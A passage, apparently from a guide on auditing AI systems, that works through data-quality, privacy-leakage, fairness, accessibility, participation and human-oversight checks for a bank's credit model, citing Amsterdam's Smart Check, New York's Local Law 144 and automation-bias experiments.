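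The auditor can measure errors by comparing a random sample of 400 training records with the original documents. If 12 are wrong, the error rate is 3%, with a margin of about 1.7 percentage points, which meets a 5% limit set in advance. To check representativeness, the auditor compares the training data with current applicants. If self-employed people make up 4% of the training data but 9% of applicants, the bank needs more of their records or evidence that the model works for them. Article 10 sets no limit for the error rate or for the difference between the training data and applicants.

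Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, which includes automated credit decisions. The assessment must describe the processing, evaluate whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The auditor checks the assessment's date, whether it covers the current version of the model, and what the data protection officer advised. The auditor also checks whether the measures work. For example, the access settings might allow 41 accounts to download the training data when the assessment limits this to three employees.

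### The gap between checklists and attacks

Published checklists cover the handling of data much better than leakage. In the framework by Buscemi and colleagues, for example, the only privacy test is for encryption. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), on the authority's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, has chapters on documentation and legal basis but none on attacks against models. The attack literature, by contrast, has methods for putting a lower limit on $\varepsilon$ but none for deciding whether the bank was allowed to use the data.

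Opinion 28/2024 comes closest to combining the two. Besides the impact assessment, it tells authorities to look for measurements of re-identification risk and reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results. But it doesn't prescribe an attack, a false positive rate or a maximum $\varepsilon$.

The bank could partly close this gap by putting a testable claim in its impact assessment, such as "LiRA with 128 shadow models flags at most 2% of members at a false positive rate of 1%." The result of 3% would refute that claim. The bank would have to justify the 2% threshold, as with its other acceptance criteria.

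### The comparison questions for privacy

An internal auditor has better ground truth for leakage than for the faithfulness of explanations because the bank knows which records it used, while someone outside the bank usually has no ground truth.

| | Membership inference and canaries | Extraction | Data handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | How reliably an attacker can tell members from non-members | Probability that the model reproduces training text | Whether data are lawful, necessary, traceable, accurate and deleted on request |
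| Ground truth | Yes, with the training list or random canaries; rarely for outsiders | Yes, by comparison with the training text; a failed attempt proves little | Yes for errors, origin and deletion; necessity and legal basis need judgement |
| Unit and threshold | TPR at a fixed FPR, or a lower limit on $\varepsilon$; no agreed threshold | Probability or number of attempts; no agreed threshold | Error rates and legal criteria, few of them numerical |
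| Access | Queries with probabilities, plus the training list; control of training for canaries | Queries and training texts | Documents, databases, logs and staff |
| Ways to sway the result | Choosing a weak attack or bland canaries; reporting only average accuracy | Blocking known prompts; allowing few attempts | Backdating documents; leaving out backups or copies |

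## Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness

This requirement covers unfair bias, accessibility and stakeholder participation. To test the bank's credit model for bias between two groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to which group. Data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity or health, so banks often don't record it. A bank that protects privacy well may therefore be unable to tell whether its model discriminates.

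### Three meanings of equal treatment

For groups A and B, the bank does know the membership. Let $D=1$ mean that the model approves an applicant, $Y=1$ that the applicant would repay, and $G$ the applicant's group. Selection-rate parity holds if the model approves the same share of each group:

$$\Pr(D=1\mid G=A)=\Pr(D=1\mid G=B).$$

Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among people who would repay:

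$$\Pr(D=1\mid Y=1,G=A)=\Pr(D=1\mid Y=1,G=B).$$

Predictive parity holds if an approval is equally reliable in both groups:

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid D=1,G=A)=\Pr(Y=1\mid D=1,G=B).$$

On the 10,000 test applicants, the bank's model misses all three:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, of all applicants | 4,700 of 6,000 (78.3%) | 2,600 of 4,000 (65.0%) | 13.3 points |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 4,500 of 5,000 (90.0%) | 2,400 of 3,000 (80.0%) | 10.0 points |
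| Would repay, of those approved | 4,500 of 4,700 (95.7%) | 2,400 of 2,600 (92.3%) | 3.4 points |

Whether these gaps are acceptable depends on whether the auditor compares selection rates or refusal rates. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The agency behind the rule calls it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. Group B's selection rate is 83% of group A's, so the model passes. But the model refuses 35% of group B and 21.7% of group A, which makes group B's refusal rate 1.6 times as high.

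By the equal opportunity criterion, the model treats group B worse than group A. It refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants in group B and 10% in group A. This 10-point gap has a margin of error of 1.7 points, so chance can't explain it.

Predictive parity supports the opposite conclusion. Among approved applicants, 7.7% in group B would default, compared with 4.3% in group A, and the bank could argue from this that the model is too generous to group B. If the auditor lets the bank choose the metric after seeing the results, the bank can pick the one that supports the finding it prefers.

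### Why the metrics conflict

No adjustment can close all three gaps completely, because the groups have different base rates: 83.3% of group A would repay and 75% of group B. The proof takes one equation. Consider the people in a group who would repay and also get approval. Their share of the group is the base rate $p$ times the true positive rate (TPR), which here means the approval rate among people who would repay. It is also the overall approval rate $s$ times the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of approved applicants who would repay. Therefore

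$$p\times\text{TPR}=s\times\text{PPV}.$$

In group A both sides equal 75%, and in group B 60%. If the TPR and the PPV are the same in both groups, dividing one group's equation by the other's leaves

$$\frac{s_B}{s_A}=\frac{p_B}{p_A}.$$

So the approval rates must differ by as much as the base rates do, unless the model approves nobody who would repay. Even a perfect model would violate selection-rate parity, because it would approve 83.3% of group A and 75% of group B.

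A better-known version of the theorem uses the false positive rate (FPR), here the approval rate among people who would default:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

If two groups repay loans at different rates, a model with the same true positive rate and false positive rate in both groups can't have the same positive predictive value in both, unless it never approves an applicant who would default.

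It is easy to read too much into these results. They rule out exact equality, but with the bank's base rates a model could satisfy equal opportunity and predictive parity and still have an approval ratio of 0.9. They also don't imply that every improvement on one metric costs something on another, although Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* makes that claim. Two possible changes for group B show the difference:

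| | Approved, of all | Approved, of those who would repay | Would repay, of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 78.3% | 90.0% | 95.7% |
| Group B now | 65.0% | 80.0% | 92.3% |
| Group B with a lower threshold | 80.0% | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| Group B with better data | 71.3% | 88.3% | 93.0% |

With the lower threshold, the bank approves 300 more people who would repay and 300 more who would default. This closes the equal-opportunity gap but more than triples the gap in predictive parity. It also treats applicants differently because of their group, which is usually unlawful for traits such as ethnicity. With better data on group B, such as records of rent payments, the model might recognise 250 more creditworthy applicants without approving any more defaulters. All three gaps would then shrink, and the FPR would stay at 20% in both groups. An auditor should therefore ask whether the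 bank has tried to improve its predictions for group B before accepting that a trade-off is unavoidable.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

The city of Amsterdam had to choose among such metrics when it built Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications. It used 15 inputs to calculate a risk score and sent every application above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

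The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared the number of wrongly flagged people with the size of each group. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, calculated other metrics for the first version as well:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
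| Wrongly flagged, of those who gave no cause for investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's metric, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. But among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The city's metric understates this difference because it divides by everyone in the group, not only those who had done nothing wrong. The last row supports the opposite conclusion, as predictive parity did at the bank.

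The percentages also imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were labelled worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. The difference may be real, or it may come from how caseworkers labelled the applicants. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers judged the same mistake more harshly in a non-Dutch applicant's file, the error rates reflect that bias, and the model can look more accurate for non-Dutch applicants than it is.

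To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Among applicants worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western nationalities, and it did the reverse among the rest. Before this change, applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as applicants with Western nationalities. Afterwards, the two groups were wrongly flagged at nearly equal rates.

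The city then ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in the summer of 2023. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, without getting better at finding real problems. The city announced the end of the pilot in November 2023. It had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

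Lighthouse Reports found the reversal hard to explain, though chance may account for some of it. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 22% of them and 18% of the men, the margin of error on that 4-point gap would be almost 4 points. The excess of flags is easier to explain, because the threshold suited training data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating. It was too low for real applications, since caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

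The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. An auditor needs this comparison to tell whether a model makes matters better or worse. An audit can also miss harm to groups that nobody chose to check. The city tested its reweighting on nationality, but Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting increased the disadvantage of full-time parents.

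A bank's labels can be biased too, for example if it declares customers in group B in default after one missed month and customers in group A after three. In that case, of the 1,000 people in group B whom the bank labels as defaulters, 300 might have repaid under group A's terms, and the model might have rejected 250 of those 300. The true TPR in group B would be 2,450 of 3,300, or 74%, instead of 80%. Selection rates don't depend on these labels, which is one reason to report them even when equal opportunity is the better metric. An auditor can look for biased labels by comparing how the bank treated late payers from each group.

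### When nobody recorded the trait

Smart Check shows that a model can be unfair even when it leaves out a protected trait, because other inputs may carry the same information. *Baseline Validation of a Bias-Mitigated Loan Screening Model*, by Danovi, Meloni and colleagues (2022), describes a model that uses only 10 of 84 available inputs and excludes gender, race and credit history. The model detected 1,461 of 1,613 bad loans. The team concludes that the results support the idea that AI can reduce bias in lending, but it reports no error rates by group, so readers can't tell from the results whether bias fell. The model's developer and a leasing company funded the work.

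To calculate such rates, the bank could ask applicants to volunteer their ethnicity, or guess it from names and addresses. People who answer may differ from those who don't, and guesses are wrong most often for people whose names aren't typical of their ethnicity, for example because they took a spouse's name.

An auditor can at least calculate how much the missing data could matter. If a group has $a$ known applicants, of whom $k$ got approval, and another $x$ applicants have no recorded group, Gerchick and colleagues bound the group's selection rate by

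$$\frac{k}{a+x}\leq s\leq\frac{k+x}{a+x}.$$

If the bank had another 1,000 applicants of unknown group, the approval rate for group B could be from 2,600 of 5,000 (52%) to 3,600 of 5,000 (72%). Dividing these rates by group A's 78.3% gives a ratio between 0.66 and 0.92, so the earlier pass is no longer certain. Knowing the decisions narrows the range. If the bank approved 700 of the 1,000, the lowest possible ratio is 0.75, which occurs if all 700 belong to group A and all 300 refused applicants belong to group B.

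EU law now gives more organisations permission to collect the missing data. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, health and religion, to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. All of them have to meet these conditions:

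- The processing is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- The organisation pseudonymises the data, limits their re-use, and controls and documents access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data.

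In January 2026, the European data protection authorities had asked that the permission stay limited to what is strictly necessary (National Law Review). Article 4a doesn't require organisations covered by the extension to look for bias. Article 10 does require this of providers of high-risk systems, and the regulation's preamble says they should be able to use the permission to prepare before that duty applies. Sex and age aren't special categories of data, so the bank can already compare men with women under the ordinary GDPR rules.

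Read strictly, the ban on access by other parties prevents an external auditor from seeing the data at all. Amsterdam faced a similar obstacle because data protection law barred it from releasing individual records. The journalists instead sent code that officials ran on the real data, and the city returned only totals (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*). This protects privacy, but the auditor has to trust the totals, and the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results. An auditor could reduce the risk of wrong totals by watching the code run or by including a few calculations with known answers.

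### Small and intersecting groups

A model can treat women and migrants fairly on average and still treat migrant women unfairly. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, raised this objection to the reweighting. But the more traits an auditor combines, the fewer people there are in each group. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic backgrounds make 40 groups. If one group contains 40 creditworthy applicants and the model approves 32, the approval rate is 80% with a margin of error of 12 points, so the auditor can't tell whether these applicants are approved less often than those in group A, whose rate is 90%.

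Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 40 comparisons at 95% confidence, a perfectly fair model would fail about two by chance. The auditor should name the most important groups in advance, pool several years of applications for the small ones, and treat any other striking result as a reason to collect more data.

### New York's compulsory bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). The audit reports an impact ratio by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The ratio is a group's selection rate divided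 by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. For tools that score candidates, the audit replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

This is selection-rate parity, so it can't show whether the tool rejects qualified people more often in one group than in another. The median is also a poor substitute for the employer's actual cut-off. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, two groups can have equal shares of candidates above the median but very different shares in the top 5%.

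Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), an earlier study of 13 reports, found that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because an audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%.

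The data behind the ratios are often incomplete. In 83% of the audits, sex or race was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most. With the bounds described above, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to a single group, which is unlikely. If they resemble the known applicants, the figure is 28%. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so ratios for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders were often absent.

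Employers may pool data with other users of the same tool, so a published audit can include few or none of the employer's own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data, and 16% of the reports did. One auditor filled in scores with a random number generator, which makes treatment look roughly equal whatever the tool does.

Few employers publish audits. Gerchick and colleagues found them for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although more than 98% reportedly use software to track applicants. Not all of that software falls under the law, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

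The city's enforcement found little more. In December 2025 an audit by the New York State Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one potential violation, while the Comptroller's team found 17 at the same companies (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The agency had received two complaints, which isn't surprising if applicants don't know that software rejected them, and staff had routed only 3 of 12 test calls correctly (*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*). The agency has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among its early priorities.

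The law has at least produced data that researchers can analyse, which voluntary audits usually have not. But the bank's model would do well under it, because an approval ratio of 0.83 looks acceptable and the law would not require anyone to report the 600 creditworthy people in group B whom the model refused.

### Paired prompts for language models

Group metrics need thousands of real cases with known outcomes, which the bank may not have for a language model that summarises loan files and recommends a decision. An auditor can test such a model with paired prompts, two versions of a file that differ only in the applicant's name:

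1. Take 1,000 real or realistic loan files and remove the names.
2. Make two copies of each, one with a name common in group A and one with a name common in group B. Use many names, because a single name may also suggest an age or a social class.
3. Submit each copy in a separate session and record the recommendation.
4. Count the pairs in which the recommendation changes, in each direction.
5. Repeat the test with two names from the same group, to measure how often the answer changes for no relevant reason.

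If the model favours the group A name in 50 pairs, the group B name in 20 and neither in the other 930, the gap is 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. Pairing makes this precision possible. With two separate sets of 1,000 files and an approval rate of 70%, the margin would be 4 points and the same gap could be due to chance.

The auditor doesn't need to know whether an applicant would repay, because the right recommendation is the same for both names. The auditor can also compare the chatbot's free-text replies, for example by hiding the names and asking raters which of two replies is more helpful, or by counting how often the chatbot asks for extra documents. Other signals can be tested the same way, for example by submitting a letter in fluent German and the same letter with a learner's mistakes.

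A result that shows no bias applies only to the signal the auditor varied. A model that ignores names may still mark people down for a foreign employer or a certain postcode. Stripping names from the input is a sensible control for a provider, but it leaves those other signals in place. Matched files with conspicuous names may also look like a test, so the auditor should use the checks for test recognition described under robustness.

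### From a gap to discrimination

None of these results proves discrimination in the legal sense. EU law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating somebody worse because of a protected trait. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers services such as loans, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of a certain ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "particular disadvantage". If the applicants present facts that suggest discrimination, the bank must prove there was none.

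If a paired test shows that the recommendation changes with the name, that is evidence of direct discrimination. The 10-point gap in equal opportunity relates to indirect discrimination. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, and the auditor can help assess whether the current model is necessary to achieve it. If the bank retrains the model without postcodes, and accuracy falls from 85% to 84.8% while the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, the use of postcodes is hard to defend as necessary. If every alternative the auditor tries lowers accuracy by several points, the bank's position is much stronger. A court still has to weigh the loss of accuracy against the reduction in the gap.

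Auditors in Europe sometimes borrow the four-fifths rule because it provides a numerical threshold. The rule has no legal force in the EU, and its legal basis in the US is weakening. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the federal guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. According to the National Law Review, the agency responsible for the guidelines planned to rescind its interpretive parts of them, with final action projected for November 2026.

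### Accessibility

ALTAI includes questions about whether people with disabilities can use the system, including those who rely on assistive technology such as screen readers, and whether the team consulted them during development. For the bank's online application and chatbot, the auditor can start with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard with precise thresholds, which are rare in this field. At the standard's middle level, for example, ordinary text needs a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background, which software can check on every page within minutes.

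Software can't determine whether a blind applicant can finish the form, so the auditor also needs people to try it. In such a test, 19 of 20 sighted volunteers might complete an application but only 13 of 20 regular screen reader users. That sample is too small to give an exact rate, but the auditor can see where the other seven gave up, perhaps at a chatbot whose new messages the screen reader doesn't announce.

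Some barriers lie in the model itself. A speech interface may misunderstand people who stammer, and a fraud filter may flag slow typing as suspicious. The auditor should measure error rates for these users separately, because a good overall average can hide poor results for them. Disability data are among the special categories of personal data, so it is usually easier to recruit volunteers than to search the bank's records.

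### Participation

Another ALTAI question is whether the organisation considered a way to include the widest possible range of stakeholders in design and development. Amsterdam could have answered yes, because in autumn 2021 it presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates. After the council commented, the city reduced the number of inputs and dropped age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project altogether, arguing that such a system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

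The Pulitzer Center quotes the project manager as doubting that the council would ever have agreed. That may be right, and consultation doesn't have to mean a veto. But the example shows that an auditor should look beyond a list of meetings and check whether the consultation started while the organisation could still abandon the project, who chose the participants, which objections led to changes, and whether the organisation gave reasons for rejecting the others. At the bank, the auditor could interview some of the participants without managers present and compare their account with the minutes. There is no score for adequate participation, and attendance figures would be a poor substitute for one.

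### The comparison questions for fairness

Researchers have many exact metrics for fairness, whereas in explainability they still argue about how to measure faithfulness. The difficulty with fairness is choosing between metrics that give conflicting results.

| | Group metrics | Paired prompts | Accessibility | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Gaps in approval or error rates between groups | Change in output when only a name or similar signal changes | Conformity with technical criteria; share of users who complete a task | Who took part, when, and what changed as a result |
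| Ground truth | Not needed for selection rates; otherwise recorded outcomes, which may be biased | Yes, the output should not change | Yes, for most technical criteria and for task completion | For dates and changes; whether influence was sufficient is a judgement |
| Unit and threshold | Percentage points or ratios; no threshold in EU law | Percentage points, no agreed threshold | Published technical thresholds, none for completion rates | None |
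| Access | Decisions, outcomes and data on protected traits | Queries | The same as any customer, plus users with disabilities | Minutes, design records and the participants |
| Ways to sway the result | Choosing the metric afterwards; pooling data; leaving out small groups | Using names that signal little; removing names but not other signals | Testing simple pages or expert users | Consulting late; choosing agreeable participants |

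## Human agency and oversight

A bank may give its loan officers a button that overrides its credit model. An auditor can confirm within a minute that the button works, but needs an experiment to find out whether the officers press it in the right cases. Published methods tend to cover controls like this button, but not how well people use them. For example, all seven methods for this requirement in the framework by Buscemi and colleagues are controls.

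Oversight concerns the people who supervise a system. The requirement also covers agency, which is the ability of users, such as customers who talk to the bank's chatbot, to make up their own minds.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

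- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system in a safe state.

Like Articles 10, 13 and 15, Article 14 applies to the credit model from December 2027. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

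*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking these duties, checklists and experiments. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the bank has made its overseers aware of automation bias. The bank could meet that requirement by showing its officers a 20-minute video, but they might still accept every recommendation. Experiments show whether oversight works, but they cost more, require expertise in psychology, and may produce results that don't carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the answers aren't clear enough. For a bank whose officers process thousands of similar files, the experiment is cheap enough to run anyway.

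### Seeding errors among sound recommendations

In a seeded-error test, the auditor mixes recommendations known to be wrong with correct ones and counts how many of the wrong ones the reviewers catch. Threat Image Projection software already tests security staff who screen X-ray images this way. It shows them fictional threats at unpredictable moments and tells them at once whether they spotted each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, recommends the technique as a model for other kinds of oversight in its guidance *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

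At the bank, the officers see the model's recommendation and then make the final decision. The test could run like this:

1. Collect 2,000 past applications for which two senior officers, working separately, agree that the recommendation is sound.
2. Plant a fault in 200 of them that a careful reader of the file could find, such as another customer's debts in the applicant's record, together with the wrong recommendation that results.
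3. Mix all 2,000 into the normal work of 20 officers over several weeks, with the usual screens and time limits.
4. Record each decision and how long it took.
5. Remove the test cases before any letter goes out, and tell the officers afterwards.

The faults have to be visible to an officer reading the file. The 1,500 errors from the bank's accuracy test would be unsuitable, because many of those applicants looked creditworthy but defaulted anyway.

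The officers overrule 60 of the 200 faulty recommendations (30%) and 90 of the 1,800 sound ones (5%). The margins of error are about 6 and 1 percentage points, or somewhat more because officers vary in skill. If the bank had claimed beforehand that its officers catch at least half of such faults, the test would refute the claim.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also recommends regularly planting anomalies and measuring how accurately and quickly staff respond, provided that the exercise harms neither the staff's performance nor any individual. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, so the bank doesn't have to follow it.

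### Separating skill from suspicion

The 30% can't be judged without the 5%, because an officer who overruled everything would catch every fault. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight. The theory turns the two rates into one measure of skill and one of caution.

Suppose an officer feels some suspicion about every recommendation and overrules it when the suspicion passes a cut-off. Suspicion of sound recommendations follows a bell curve, and suspicion of faulty ones follows another of the same width, further to the right. The sensitivity, $d'$ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The officers overrule 5% of sound recommendations, so their cut-off lies 1.64 standard deviations above the first peak. They miss 70% of faulty ones, so it lies 0.52 standard deviations above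 the second. $d'$ is therefore about 1.1.

With $H$ for the share of faults caught and $F$ for the share of sound recommendations wrongly overruled, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas as

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H)+\Phi^{-1}(F)\right].$$

A $d'$ of 0 means an officer can't tell faulty recommendations from sound ones. At 1.1, an officer shown one of each side by side would pick out the faulty one almost 80% of the time. The criterion, $c$, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the cut-off. A positive value means the officer leans towards accepting recommendations.

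The two measures help the auditor to tell which remedies work. Suppose the bank first warns its officers to be more suspicious, and later tries showing them the original documents beside each recommendation instead:

| | Faults caught | Sound recommendations overruled | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| After the warning | 61% | 20% | 1.12 | 0.28 |
| With the documents | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |

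The warning and the documents were equally effective at helping the officers catch faults. But the warning only made them more willing to overrule the AI system, while the documents made them better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones.

Results for individual officers need care because each of the 20 saw only about ten faults. If an officer caught none, their catch rate would be zero, and $\Phi^{-1}(0)$ is minus infinity. The usual correction adds half a case to the number of catches and one to the number of faults, which gives a rate of $0.5/11$, or 4.5%, instead of zero.

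### Why the override rate says so little

Banks already log overrides, so it is tempting to skip the experiment and use the override rate. Consider two branches that handle 10,000 applications each:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty recommendations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Faults caught | 90 (90%) | 100 (10%) |
| Sound recommendations overruled | 99 (1%) | 90 (1%) |
| Override rate | 1.9% | 1.9% |
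| Faults that reach applicants | 10 | 900 |

North and South have identical override rates, although North has a good model and attentive officers and South has a bad model and inattentive ones. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure is ambiguous in the same way, since it may reflect justified trust or a lack of independent judgement. Review times can help distinguish the two. If an officer confirms each refusal after 12 seconds and the file takes four minutes to read, the officer hasn't read the whole file, and the auditor has little need to plant faults to test whether the officer notices them.

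A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. In the seeded test, the officers corrected 60 faulty recommendations but wrongly overrode 90 sound ones, so they made the decisions worse overall. At those rates, they correct more recommendations than they spoil only if at least 14% are faulty. If the true figure is 1%, then among 10,000 applications they correct 30 and spoil 495. To defend the review in that case, the bank would have to argue that a missed fault does more than 16 times as much harm as a mistaken override.

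The test is also limited because faults are rarer in ordinary work. The EDPS notes that vigilance declines when a system seldom fails. Officers who come across a fault in every tenth file may be more alert than usual, so a 30% catch rate probably overstates how well they would do in ordinary work. Spreading the 200 faults over a longer period would make the test more realistic but slower.

### Experiments on automation bias

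Experts can lose much of their accuracy when an AI system misleads them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience therefore limited the loss of accuracy but didn't prevent it. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict error rates in a hospital.

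Small obstacles can also weaken oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. At the bank, the auditor can count the steps needed to accept a recommendation and to overrule it. If accepting takes one click and overruling takes a written justification and a manager's signature, the extra effort may explain part of the 70% that officers miss.

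A reviewer may also miss a fault through ignorance. To distinguish this from automation bias, researchers can record a reviewer's judgement before showing the system's output, then count how often wrong output overturns a correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on automation bias in pathology, describes this measure. However, asking for a first judgement can reduce automation bias, so a bank that doesn't normally ask for one would look better in the audit than in practice.

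People can also make the opposite error and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries on a simulated target identification task. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were better than the public at judging how far to trust the algorithm. Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it, since the cadets volunteered and differ from the public in other ways.

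### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The experiment closest to the bank's situation comes from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group decided alone. A second saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the third group that relying on its model might lead them to discriminate.

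The participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and against Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion. Even when a model rated one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. The two findings are compatible because people can reject much of the advice and still move towards it on average. An auditor therefore can't take frequent disagreement as proof that reviewers neutralise a model's bias. The warning about discrimination didn't neutralise it either, which suggests that making overseers aware of their own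 bias, as Article 14 requires, may not be enough.

The setting was artificial, since participants saw six characteristics per applicant and no real files. In follow-up interviews and workshops, however, 13 of them plausibly explained that they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

The bank's auditor should break down overrides by group. If officers reverse 10% of the model's refusals in group A and 5% in group B, they may be adding a bias of their own. The auditor can test for this by planting the same faults in matched files from both groups and comparing the officers' decisions.

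### Explanations as an aid to oversight

Evidence is mixed on whether good explanations would make a bank's officers better reviewers. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of a machine learning system. They chose significantly less accurately when the system's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites research that found simple explanations reduce over-reliance when the task is difficult and people have an incentive to get it right.

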